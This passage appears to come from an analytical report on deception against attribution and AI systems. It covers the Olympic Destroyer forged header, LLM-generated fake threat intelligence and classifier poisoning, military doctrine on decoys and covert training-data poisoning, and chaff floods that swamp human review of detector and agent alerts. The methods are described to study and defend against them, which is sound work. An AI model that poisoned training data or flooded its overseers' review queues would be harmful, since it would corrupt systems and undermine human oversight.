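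Two programs can share code because they have the same author, because both authors took it from a public source, or because one author copied the other. The similarity score is the same in all three cases. Recorded Future says that when analysts accept matches of only a few functions, they can use the same file to make a coherent case against China, North Korea or Russia.

Comparing behaviour has a similar limit. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) studies attackers who alter the inputs of simple machine learning models. It describes each attacker by knowledge, capability and objective, and proves that different attackers can produce exactly the same attack on linear models. Even a defender who knows two of these characteristics cannot work out the third from one attack. Yet defences built around an inferred attacker gave about 90–100% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the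 real one. A defender may therefore not need to know who attacked a system in order to repair it, but a government would need to know before retaliating.

### The forged header

Kaspersky's software linked the wiper to the wrong culprit because of its Rich header, a hidden list that Microsoft's programming tools write into most Windows programs. The header records which tools built the program and how many parts each one produced. This combination can be distinctive enough to serve as a fingerprint. Kaspersky's similarity system found that the wiper's header matched Lazarus malware 100% and matched no other file in its collection, clean or malicious.

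In a second post on Securelist, the researchers explained how they tested the match and found that the header could not belong to the file. According to the header, the wiper was built with Visual Studio 6, a toolset from 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolset came out, and it contained the kind of start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers rebuilt nearly the same program with the 2010 version, the new header listed 58 parts written in C and 14 in C++, while the wiper's header listed 11 and 3.

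The researchers also found another copy of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, whose header appeared genuine. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay before shutdown from this copy. They had built it at 10:42 GMT, after the attack on the hotels began, and the researchers suspect that they forgot to fake the header because they were in a hurry.

The mismatch proves that somebody copied the header, but it does not show who did. Lazarus could in theory have planted a clumsy clue against itself to look framed. Kaspersky's researchers thought this unlikely because they saw no motive and the methods differed from those of Lazarus. Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 or more characters, whereas the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123".

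### Which mistakes were human

Kaspersky's system correctly identified the two headers as identical. The mistake was inferring a common author from the match. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* describes how the match, together with similarities in method, led the company's researchers to conclude provisionally that Lazarus was responsible. They changed their minds after working at one of the affected sites and checking each feature by hand. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits Igor Soumenkov with noticing the mismatch. The technical post gives a more flattering account, in which the match "felt like a false flag from the beginning". Different members of the team may have reacted differently. The company did not publicly blame Lazarus.

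Intezer, an Israeli company, announced links to Chinese groups three days after the attack. Its software had found real overlaps in code, but people judged them worth announcing as a lead. In Recorded Future's *False Flags From Olympic Destroyer*, an analyst calls the amount of shared code extremely small. Recorded Future found similarities to Lazarus but declined to name a culprit.

Microsoft's case is the only one in which the software's output appears to have been wrong. Its detection system flagged possible use of EternalRomance, an attack on Windows that NotPetya had also used. The security team announced this, then retracted it a couple of days later because nobody could confirm it. The unused data structures may have triggered the alert. The error concerned the attack technique, but it could easily have led to blaming the wrong culprit.

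The attackers could do all this just by controlling the file that a company's software would examine, without tampering with the software or its database.

### The attribution to Russian military intelligence

On 19 October 2020 the United Kingdom and the United States publicly attributed the attack to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Security researchers call the unit Sandworm. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) describes the attribution as "almost certainly" correct, which it defines as a probability of at least 95%. It also says the unit tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

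The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) charges six officers and alleges that the unit planned the forgery, analysing Lazarus malware, tools and wipers in the months before the attack in order to imitate them. It gives the motive as retaliation for the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag, which followed the exposure of a state doping programme.

The indictment names only Lazarus as a group that the unit imitated. The clues pointing to China may also have been deliberate, as the British statement implies, but Mimikatz explains the largest of them without anyone having planted it.

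The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) notes that the charges are accusations and the defendants are presumed innocent. The indictment often gives the minute an event happened but rarely explains how investigators found out. Outsiders therefore can't verify much of the case against the GRU, although they can repeat the test that showed the header was forged.

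Demers said in *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* that the attempt to blame North Korea failed and that security researchers had already attributed the attack to Sandworm. But the attempt took up investigators' time and led several companies to publish fruitless leads.

### What a clue is worth once others can fake it

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a clue is if the suspect is guilty with how probable it is if someone else is:

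likelihood ratio = *P*(clue | suspect) / *P*(clue | someone else)

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose that an analyst initially gives Lazarus a 20% chance of being responsible, or odds of 1 to 4. Half of Lazarus's malware carries a certain header, which also occurs by coincidence in 1 in 10,000 files from other groups. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. If the analyst finds the header in the attack's malware, the odds rise to 1,250 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

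Let *g* be the probability that another attacker would plant the header deliberately. The probability of seeing it when someone else is guilty becomes *g* + (1 − *g*) × 0.0001.

| Probability that another attacker plants the header | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Lazarus is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50 | 93% |
| 10% | 5 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but whatever values are used, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/*g*, however rare the header is. A perfect match with no overlap elsewhere makes coincidence unlikely but gives no information about forgery. A more accurate similarity system would therefore not have helped.

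Attackers are more likely to forge a clue if it takes little effort and if they expect analysts to check it. Few analysts used Rich headers in early 2018, so it was reasonable to treat a match as some evidence of who was responsible. Securelist describes the forgery as a gamble that a researcher would find the header. When analysts publish a feature that they used to identify a group, other attackers learn what to copy.

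More clues of the same kind add little to the first, because an attacker who has studied Lazarus's malware can plant them all at once. Three clues with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would have a combined ratio of 125 only if they were independent.

### Fake text in threat intelligence

Investigators also rely on threat intelligence, meaning reports of new attacks, weaknesses and culprits. Many organisations use systems that collect it automatically from social media, blogs and forums, where anyone can post. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) tested how easily fake text gets into such a system.

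The process started with 11,074 genuine tweets about security. For each tweet, a program picked the three words that most affected how it was classified, and ChatGPT-4o rewrote the text around them so that it looked technical but was no longer about security. In one example, a "Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability" became a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module". Three security professionals then removed the 1,340 least convincing rewrites, leaving 9,734.

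A specialised classifier for security-related tweets accepted 97% of the fakes. When the researchers used ChatGPT-4o as the classifier, it accepted 75%, although it had generated the texts itself. ChatGPT-5-mini accepted 68%. With fakes based on longer professional reports, the figures were 96%, 76% and 69%.

Shafee and colleagues also tried flooding the system with variations on genuine warnings. The specialised classifier accepted 88% of 110,740 paraphrases and 82% of 23,547 texts in which a program had swapped product names and similar details. This was arguably correct, since the classifier's task was to recognise the topic, but the accepted texts would still fill an analyst's screen.

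In the last experiment, the researchers added the 9,402 fakes that had fooled the specialised classifier to its training data, labelled as genuine. Over seven rounds of retraining, its F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.57, by which point 46% of the "security" examples were fake. The score was still above 0.9 after 4,500 fakes, when about 29% of those examples were fake. An attacker would therefore need to supply a very large part of the data to ruin this classifier.

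The study shows that a topic filter does not check facts. The fake reports did not accuse anyone, so the study does not show that such reports can shift the blame for an attack. The human check was also weak, because the three professionals knew the texts were artificial and judged only whether they looked realistic. The researchers then used the same judgements to represent analysts approving alerts.

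There is little evidence from real operations, and Shafee and colleagues note that organisations rarely disclose deliberate poisoning of threat intelligence. Better-known cases involve criminals advertising stolen data that turns out to be invented or old. News outlets and intelligence feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone checks them.

### Red herrings in attack signatures

The Polygraph experiment described earlier had already shown in 2006 that planted clues could mislead programs that learn signatures, the patterns used to recognise further copies of a worm.

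James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song showed in the same year that the worm itself could carry the red herrings. Suppose that a worm needs elements A and B to work, and its author adds X, Y and Z, which do nothing. If every sample contains all five, a program that learns signatures from those samples may require all five for a match. When the worm drops X, the signature no longer matches it. The program can learn a new signature from A, B, Y and Z, but the worm then drops Y. Each useless element gives the worm more time to spread undetected.

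The program wrongly treated every feature the samples shared as essential to the worm. Analysts make a similar error when they treat every feature common to a group's malware as identifying the group.

### What monitoring can detect

The Rich header failed a consistency test that a program could run on every new file. The program would compare the build tools listed in the header with those evident from the code. It would raise some false alarms, because compressing or protecting software also alters its structure. It would also miss a more careful forgery in which the header matched the code.

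Contradictory clues are a second warning sign. Recorded Future judged that overlaps with so many unrelated groups might indicate a false flag, an operation designed to look like someone else's. But ordinary malware also resembles several groups' malware when its authors use the same free tools as those groups. Monitoring software should therefore exclude known public code before it looks for contradictions. In this case, that would have eliminated most of the link to APT3.

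Monitoring can also trace each report's evidence to its source. Talos, Intezer, Recorded Future and Kaspersky all examined the same malware family. If all four had named Lazarus because of the same header, their agreement would have been no stronger evidence than a single report. A threat-intelligence system can record the sample or original post behind every claim and count those origins instead of reports, so that ten feeds repeating one tweet count as one source.

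Shafee and colleagues recommend checking the age and behaviour of the accounts that post warnings, and comparing the content with public catalogues of known weaknesses. But a system that waits for confirmation loses time. According to earlier work they cite, some tweets mentioned a weakness up to 148 days before the US national database listed it. An organisation could let an unconfirmed warning prompt a check of its own computers, but keep the warning out of the training data and out of any decision about blame.

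### Weighing clues by the cost of forgery

Analysts can rank clues by how hard they are to fake. Copying a file name requires only a web search, and copying a header requires one sample of the group's malware. To copy an unpublished function, a forger must obtain the group's malware and reverse-engineer it. Faking a connection to servers that a group has used for months requires control of those servers, or at least long preparation. The indictment alleges such a connection, stating that one of the accused sent deceptive emails to an Olympic timekeeping company from infrastructure also used in the malware attack.

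Records that the attackers do not know about are harder still to fake. Kaspersky's researchers obtained some from an infected hotel, including network logs that led to a server in Argentina. Someone had bought the server through a Bulgarian reseller, using a Norwegian address that belonged to a service for hiding users' locations. The researchers also connected the server to a web domain registered with Swedish contact details, and the email address given for the domain led to a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. Such evidence is hard to forge but often incomplete. The intelligence agencies that hold the best of it are the least likely to share it, as Rascagnères and Mercer point out, so public debate depends heavily on the clues that are easiest to fake.

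### Dismissing a true clue

Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) warned that such forgeries could undermine confidence in security research as well as incriminate the innocent. An analyst who has seen one forgery may start to mistake genuine clues for forgeries. Rascagnères and Mercer thought the unused data structures, which were reminiscent of NotPetya, were probably a trap but might be left over from an abandoned feature. The indictment later named the officers Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin as developers of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. The structures may still have been planted deliberately, but the connection they suggested was real if the indictment is right.

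Kaspersky's researchers made similar misjudgements. They dismissed as rumour a *Washington Post* report that Russian military spies were responsible, because it relied on anonymous officials and contained nothing they could verify. They also noticed that the attackers used online services similar to those used by Sofacy, a Russian-language group, and asked whether someone was trying to frame it. The similarity correctly pointed to Russia, though not to the unit responsible.

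The likelihood ratio helps analysts avoid this error. A clue that anyone could fake has a ratio close to 1, so it should barely change the odds. An analyst can count it in the suspect's favour only if there is reason to think that impostors leave it more often than the suspect does, which would put the ratio below 1. The resemblance to NotPetya never met this condition, but the copied header did once the researchers had found the mismatch, because Lazarus had little reason to forge its own fingerprint.

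## Military plans to deceive an opponent's AI

Armies have long planted false evidence to mislead enemy scouts, and some now plan to mislead enemy AI in the same way. The most detailed public plans come from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, whose writers call this "counter-AI warfare". Singer and Graham (2025) summarise their ideas in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, an article for the US news site Defense One. Most of the evidence is stated doctrine, which shows interest rather than capability.

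### Data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025 an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, probably by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, argued that the surest way to defeat an opponent's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) reports that the article is based on the expectation that opponents such as the United States will rely heavily on AI, and that it calls on the PLA to disrupt their algorithms as well as adopt its own.

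Attacks on data include feeding the opponent junk or corrupted training examples, but many of the methods Singer and Graham list are physical. Coatings and emitters (devices that give off false signals) change how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors, so that a model misidentifies it as a different vehicle. They can also imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration. Chinese companies already sell some of this equipment. JX Gauss, for example, advertises a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts.

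Attacks on algorithms exploit how a model reaches its decisions. Some models learn by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores each result. An attacker who disturbs the signals used to calculate the reward can make such a model search fruitlessly. PLA commentary also suggests probing an opponent's algorithms to see how they respond, then manoeuvring in ways that don't fit the patterns the algorithms have learned.

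A "soft kill", one of two kinds of attack on computing power, floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise and false signals to tie up the opponent's computers. Suppose a system can examine 1,000 signals a minute and normally receives 600. If the attacker adds 600 false ones, the backlog grows by 200 a minute. After an hour it reaches 12,000, and each new signal waits 12 minutes, by which time a mobile gun may have fired and left. The operators can examine the most urgent signals first, but the attacker will try to make the false ones look urgent. Civilian analysts can be overloaded in the same way.

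A "hard kill" destroys data centres and communication links with weapons or cyberattacks. Ukraine has already attacked data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, though such attacks don't show that anyone can deceive the models running in them. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien (2026) expects data centres to become targets in conflicts short of war too. Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine the legal questions raised by both Russian and Ukrainian attacks. Civilians also depend on many of these centres, and Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about where to build them and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war.

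Chinese texts on deception need careful reading because they may not reflect what units actually do. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, their review of more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals. They also found that PLA writers worry about their own side's AI, including scarce data, backdoors and commanders who don't understand the technology. An article in PLA Daily (2020) had already called algorithms based on big data fragile in the face of "toxic data". Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper has more recently warned of models that alter facts to suit their users. China's interest in attacking other countries' AI probably comes partly from knowing the weaknesses of its own.

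### The ambush at Zhurihe

Singer and Graham's main example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training base in the Gobi Desert. In PLA exercises, Red represents the PLA and Blue its enemy, the reverse of Western practice (Logan, 2017, *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises*). Blue fired at night on what it took to be Red's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

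The Red commander then explained that Red had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real targets, and Blue gave away its own positions by firing at them.

This is decent evidence that PLA units rehearse deception against AI-assisted targeting, but we can learn little from it about how well the deception would work in a war. Singer and Graham do not report how many decoys Red used, what Blue's software did or how Blue performed without decoys. Both sides were Chinese, so the exercise did not test an American system. Deaths and equipment losses are also simulated. The War Zone's *When You Get “Killed” In A Chinese Wargame Smoke Pops Out* describes soldiers at Zhurihe wearing sensors like those used in laser tag, with smoke canisters that go off when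 they are "hit".

A military newspaper or commander also has reason to publicise a clever victory. Kao Min-sheng (2017), a Taiwanese major who studied PLA training after a parade at Zhurihe, wrote that the PLA's drive for realism was meant to end habitual faking in exercises. However, Ko Yu-cheng (2018) wrote in the Taiwanese army's armour quarterly that Zhurihe has a professional Blue force to play the enemy. A permanent opponent should be harder to fool than a unit that plays the role for a week, though it can follow a script just as well.

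A trap set during an American exercise in Germany in early 2025 might have worked without any AI. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes how a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division placed radio emitters next to inflatable guns and hid its real guns elsewhere. The opposing force detected the signals, sent a drone or a scout to confirm that there were guns, mistook the decoys for real ones, and fired at them on three occasions. The brigade's radars tracked the shells back to their source, and simulated return fire destroyed the opponent's artillery. Colonel Josh Glonek, who commanded the brigade, did not mention AI-assisted targeting.

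The war in Ukraine has made this sort of deception more valuable. Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, observes that detection there often leads to immediate attack, which leaves little time to doubt a target. The Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024), citing American media, reports that Russia has used expensive Iskander-M and cruise missiles to hunt HIMARS rocket launchers, and that Ukraine has built wooden and inflatable copies to draw the missiles. The reports establish that both armies use decoys on a large scale. Measuring how well the decoys work would require knowing how many missiles hit copies and how many hit real launchers, and an army that knows the first number has good reason to keep it secret.

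### When a decoy becomes poison

A decoy deceives a model already in use, and the error ends when the decoy leaves the sensors' view. Poisoned training data may cause a model to make mistakes months later and far away.

A decoy can also poison training data when an army reuses its recordings. For example, a drone may film an inflatable howitzer, and an analyst may label the film "howitzer". If the army adds that film to the training data for the next version of its recognition model, the decoy becomes a poisoned training example. The new model may learn that a howitzer can have a cold engine and leave no tracks in the mud, which makes the next inflatable gun more convincing. If the analyst recognises the fake and labels it correctly, the same film makes the model better at spotting decoys.

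Automatic labelling makes this worse. If the current model labels the recordings, it will mislabel exactly the decoys that already fool it. Retraining then reinforces the mistakes the army most needs to correct.

Decoys can also create false records of success. At Zhurihe, Blue would have recorded a string of destroyed batteries if the controllers had not intervened. In 2023, a weapons researcher who posts as Calibre Obscura saw a very good copy of an American howitzer and wondered how many fakes had ended up on Oryx, a public list of equipment losses in the Ukraine war. A model trained on a list containing fakes, or an army that used one to score its targeting software, would count hits on decoys as successes.

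An army can avoid most of this by keeping uncertain recordings out of the training data until someone has confirmed what they show. In wartime, however, the army may never get that confirmation, because the enemy holds the ground where the target stood.

### The argument for covert poisoning

Some Western and Taiwanese officers and analysts also want to corrupt their opponents' AI. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI before a war begins. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti considers this cheap for the attacker and expensive for the victim, and thinks it can be done without firing a shot.

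The proposed legal basis is Title 50 of the US Code, which governs covert action, meaning unacknowledged government operations to influence conditions abroad. The president must approve them in a formal finding and notify Congress. Conti would also have planners follow the principles of the law of armed conflict, although these don't bind a state in peacetime. Planners would poison only military systems, avoid excessive harm to civilians and act only for a concrete military advantage, but a state that met all these conditions would still be a hybrid actor.

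Title 50 determines who in Washington may approve an operation, but an approved operation may still be unlawful under international law. The promise to protect civilians is also hard to keep, because the planners cannot test the finished enemy model. Conti wants the planted behaviour to appear only in clearly defined military situations, but later training can weaken or remove such behaviour, as the pretraining experiments described earlier showed, and the attacker does not control that training. A model that confuses vehicles in ways nobody intended could direct fire at a bus. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that faulty military AI can lead to misidentified targets, more civilian harm and unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control.

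Conti acknowledges that an opponent may keep using a damaged system and blame the United States when the system kills civilians. Conti suggests careful targeting, oversight and an information campaign prepared in advance, but this is a weak answer because the accusation could be partly true.

Conti wants poisoning to make enemy models fail and also to make enemy commanders lose confidence in them. These benefits are in tension, because commanders lose confidence only when they suspect that something is wrong, and then they are likely to check the data. An attacker who wants the planted error to survive until a war has to keep the enemy's trust in the models.

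Access is also difficult, because a military's own recordings are not on the open web. Conti thinks a recruited insider would have the best chance of success but carry the highest risk. Retaliation against the United States would be easier, because the country relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data that outsiders can reach. Conti treats this as a reason to prepare both attack and defence, but it is at least as good a reason to secure American data first.

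*From Data to Victory*, an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, urges the armed forces to seek "analytic superiority", which includes degrading an opponent's ability to collect data and build models. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, Chang Chih-wei fears that Chinese software will work out where Taiwan has hidden its forces, and recommends that Taiwan's navy counter it with data pollution and tactical lures. The lures are safer because the law of war has long permitted decoys and camouflage as ruses and because, unlike polluted data, a decoy cannot cause an error years later in a place its makers never considered.

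### Military systems that read civilian data

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that corrupting data becomes a military strategy once armed forces depend on AI to analyse large amounts of it, and that this could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They list the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI to support military decisions. Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases.

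Deceiving Chinese military AI would affect civilians because some of the systems the PLA has sought use civilian data. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some are for systems that crawl the web and combine news, social media and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. The budgets are mostly small and the deadlines short, so many of these systems may never have gone beyond experiments.

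To mislead such a system, an attacker would have to falsify the news, maps or business records it collects. Journalists, companies and rescue services use them too, and developers, including some in the attacker's own country, collect many of the same pages to train chatbots. The attacker also can't be sure how the opponent will respond to a false forecast. False signs of an approaching attack could provoke the opponent into attacking. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception against Chinese sensors, but they warn that reliance on AI to interpret world events could make escalation harder to control.

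### Checking one sensor against another

The main defence against decoys is to compare different kinds of sensor. PLA Daily (2021) reports that Zhao Zhi, a squad leader in a Chinese artillery unit, failed a camouflage test that his squad had always passed. Earlier inspections had used ordinary drone photographs, but this time the examiners also used infrared. They found the squad's gun because the infrared image, unlike the photograph, showed its engine through the camouflage net.

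A program can make such comparisons continuously and flag a gun that appears on camera but gives off no heat, or a radio signal with no vehicle near it. Some of these alarms will be false, because a real gun that has stood unused all night is also cold.

The program can also check whether reported movements are physically possible. If two position reports sent ten minutes apart place a ship at points 60 kilometres apart, it would have to travel at 360 kilometres an hour. Either a report is false, a clock is wrong or two ships are using the same identity. This check takes little computing power and catches careless forgeries, but a forger who knows a ship's top speed can invent a track that passes.

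Another sign is a sudden change in the model's confidence scores for its identifications. Noise or unfamiliar camouflage may lower the scores across a whole area, and a row of identical decoys may produce unusually similar scores. A good decoy gets the same high score as a real gun, so its score alone won't reveal it. Operators also need a record of normal scores in different seasons and landscapes, or they will mistake the effects of the first snowfall for an attack.

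An army can measure its system's errors directly by setting out vehicles and decoys, knowing which are real, and regularly checking what the system reports. According to Singer and Graham, a Chinese air force drone regiment did something similar in August 2023 when it mixed real and fake targets in its training. If a system normally recognises 90% of test vehicles, it should find about 18 out of 20. It would find 14 or fewer by chance only about once in 90 tests, so such a result is worth investigating. As a trusted reference set, these targets can reveal general damage from poisoned data, but not a backdoor with an unknown trigger or a kind of decoy the testers have never seen.

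Operators need testing as well. Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which analysts receive AI outputs that are plausible but unreliable. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* similarly proposed war games in which commanders practise recognising and overruling bad advice.

### When every sensor is deceived

Comparing sensors exposes a decoy only if at least one of them can distinguish it from the real target. In the American exercise, the opposing force compared radio signals with what it observed directly, but the brigade had faked both.

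An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that an army has 10 real guns and 30 decoys. The enemy's first sensor recognises 80% of the real guns but also mistakes 40% of the decoys for guns. A second sensor of a different kind has the same error rates, and the enemy fires only when both identify a gun. In the last row, 95% of the decoys that fool the first sensor also fool the second.

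| Rule for firing | Real guns targeted | Decoys targeted | Decoys as a share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 6.4 | 4.8 | 43% |
| Both sensors, decoys built to fool both | 6.4 | 11.4 | 64% |

When the two sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor removes more than half of the false targets. Against decoys built to fool both sensors, it does more harm than good, because it still misses some real guns but lets nearly all the decoys through, and the enemy is more confident when two sensors agree.

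A May 2021 article in PLA Daily describes networks of sensors whose reports confirm one another, while the Chinese counter-AI texts recommend decoys that fake radar, heat, visual and vibration signatures together. Each extra signature makes a decoy more expensive, so cross-checking still reduces the number of good decoys an opponent can afford.

Waiting for a third sensor takes time, and armies buy AI to save time. The same 2021 article estimates that the time between observing a target and attacking it fell from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and to almost nothing with armed drones in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. An army that accepts a delay can also look for signs that are hard to stage, such as supply trucks visiting a gun or shells coming from it.

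A sensor that the opponent doesn't know about is better still, although the advantage may be brief. Zhao's squad found a way to pass the test about a month after learning about the infrared camera.

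## Floods and slow drift against detection systems

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that sends fabricated stories to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to check whether the stories are true. It tries to overwhelm people, much as armies hope to overwhelm an opponent's sensors with false signals, and it does not need any machine learning system to fail. Many automated detectors send their alarms to people for review, so an attacker who triggers more alarms than the reviewers can check can hide a real attack in the queue. An attacker can also make small changes slowly enough that a detector which keeps retraining accepts each one as normal.

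### How Operation Overload works

The Russian activist group Antibot4Navalny and the news agency AFP exposed part of the campaign in January 2024 and called it Matryoshka. Microsoft calls it Storm-1679. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart et al., 2024) then showed that the campaign was larger. It documents more than 250 fabricated items and 221 emails that 20 organisations had received since August 2023, as well as fake accounts on X that had contacted more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries.

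A story usually appears first on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on pro-Kremlin websites, including the Pravda network. Accounts on X post it in replies to newsrooms and ask them to check it. Finally, supposed private citizens email the newsrooms links to the earlier posts. A journalist who searches for the story therefore finds it in several places.

The fakes are also used to support one another. A doctored photograph of graffiti may reappear in a fake newspaper article, as if a real newspaper had reported on it. More than 85% of the about 150 videos carried the logo of a real media outlet. Forensic software found signs of forgery in 42 of 53 graffiti pictures, but the signs were weak in 10 of those 42, so a newsroom could not rely on the software alone.

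It is less clear who runs the campaign. Meyer (2026), in *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, cites two reports that link it to the Social Design Agency, the sanctioned company that planned fake reference sites to influence chatbots. Their evidence is shared tactics and distribution networks, and a Telegram channel listed in a leaked presentation. VIGINUM and the EU's diplomatic service say only that the campaign is pro-Russian.

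Atanasova and colleagues infer two aims: to exhaust fact-checkers, and to get false claims repeated in articles that debunk them. They infer the first from the volume of material and the choice of targets. Direct evidence supports the second. In February 2024, after a journalist at the German newsroom CORRECTIV gave one of the senders feedback on the stories, the sender asked whether CORRECTIV's work could be "seen by as many people as possible".

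### What the campaign achieved

The campaign has taken up fact-checkers' time, but the known amount is modest. For about 50 of the fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and by media reporting on their work, or five per fake. If each article took four hours, the total would be 1,000 hours, a little over half a working year for one person. The true total was higher, because the sample covers only about a fifth of the known fakes and omits checks that never led to an article. The emails alone can hardly have overwhelmed the 20 organisations, which supplied about 11 each over roughly nine months, although emails from late 2023 are missing.

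Some of the cost came from duplicated work, since certain stories drew dozens of articles. Some of the duplication was useful, because articles in different languages reach different readers.

SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* describes how the emails affected fact-checkers in southeast Europe. Staff at Faktograf in Croatia took the first few emails for genuine enquiries. A fact-checker in Montenegro complained of wasted minutes, but the emails did not disrupt the newsroom's overall work. The effect faded once fact-checkers recognised the emails and warned one another.

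The campaign also struggled to reach the public. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covers roughly 300 accounts active between April and June 2025. X removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, while TikTok and Bluesky each removed more than 90%. ISD found no notable engagement by real users with the posts that remained.

One exception earlier that year was a video falsely claiming that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. It reached millions of people after accounts outside the network reposted it. The video was one of 135 items ISD identified in its analysis. The typical post is therefore a poor guide to the campaign's reach, because one successful post can reach more people than all the others combined.

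Exposure has not stopped the campaign. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* update of September 2024 reported that the campaign had turned to the US presidential election. By June 2025, CheckFirst had counted over 700 more emails and nearly 600 more fakes, which misused the identities of over 180 people and institutions.

The Matryoshka network remained active around elections in 2026. Meyer reports that the German research centre CeMAS recorded 141 different videos about state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August, with false accusations against 53 politicians. In September, Lautman's *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (2026) described 16 videos in which American celebrities appeared to tell people not to vote for Democrats. The Robert Lansing Institute's *‘Matryoshka’ Targets Spain* (2026) reported increased activity in Spain in November, the month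 of the country's elections.

Researchers disagree about how much attention to give the fakes. ISD recommends reporting on the campaign only when it reaches real users, changes tactics or leaves patterns in large datasets that could help detect it. CheckFirst advises journalists who discuss a fake to explain the wider campaign behind it. Ignoring a fake avoids publicising the campaign, but it may leave a data void that a chatbot fills from the Pravda sites. If one newsroom published a debunk and others linked to it, they would fill the void with less work and less publicity for the campaign than if they published dozens of separate articles.

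### Chaff against automated detectors

Chaff is worthless input sent in quantity, named after the metal strips that aircraft drop to fill radar screens with false echoes. When people review a detector's alerts, chaff exploits the same imbalance as Operation Overload. A program can produce thousands of false alarms, but a person needs minutes to dismiss each one.

*Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* is an entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. It describes attackers who use chaff data to increase the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting wrong results. It also covers attackers who make an AI agent produce a stream of minor events or actions that need human review. Human approval is a good defence against a backdoored agent, but only if the reviewer has time to read what they are approving.

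In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States also describe attackers who once sought to steal data or control a network and now want to change what an AI system does. These attackers might, for instance, slow the system down or flood its output with false positives. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who has already broken into the surrounding software can often do this more easily than one who has to calculate deceptive inputs. Their paper is a survey and does not measure how well a flood works.

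The method is older than today's AI systems. In 2001 a program called Stick generated traffic that matched the published rules of Snort, a free network intrusion detector, and set off many false alarms. Snort's developers then added a check for whether a packet belonged to an established connection. Attackers could still set off false alarms, but they had to open real connections first, which takes more effort and makes the sender's address harder to fake.

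### A team that can review 200 alerts

Suppose that a security team can review 200 alerts a day and normally gets 150, five of them real. It reads everything and finds all five. An attacker then adds 850 false alerts, bringing the total to 1,000. If the team picks 200 at random, the number of real alerts it can expect to find is:

5 × 200 / 1,000 = 1

Each real alert has an 80% chance of going unread. The chance that the team finds none of the five is about 0.8⁵, or one in three. The team cannot catch up the next day, because the backlog grows by 800 alerts a day while the flood lasts.

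The team has better options than random review. The table compares them using invented but plausible figures.

| Response | Items to review | Real alerts found | What the team may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 200 of 1,000 alerts | 1 on average | Most real alerts, whatever they look like |
| Triage: review the 200 most urgent | 200 | 4 | Real attacks that look minor |
| Grouping: combine near-duplicates | 180 groups | 5 | Real attacks that resemble the chaff |
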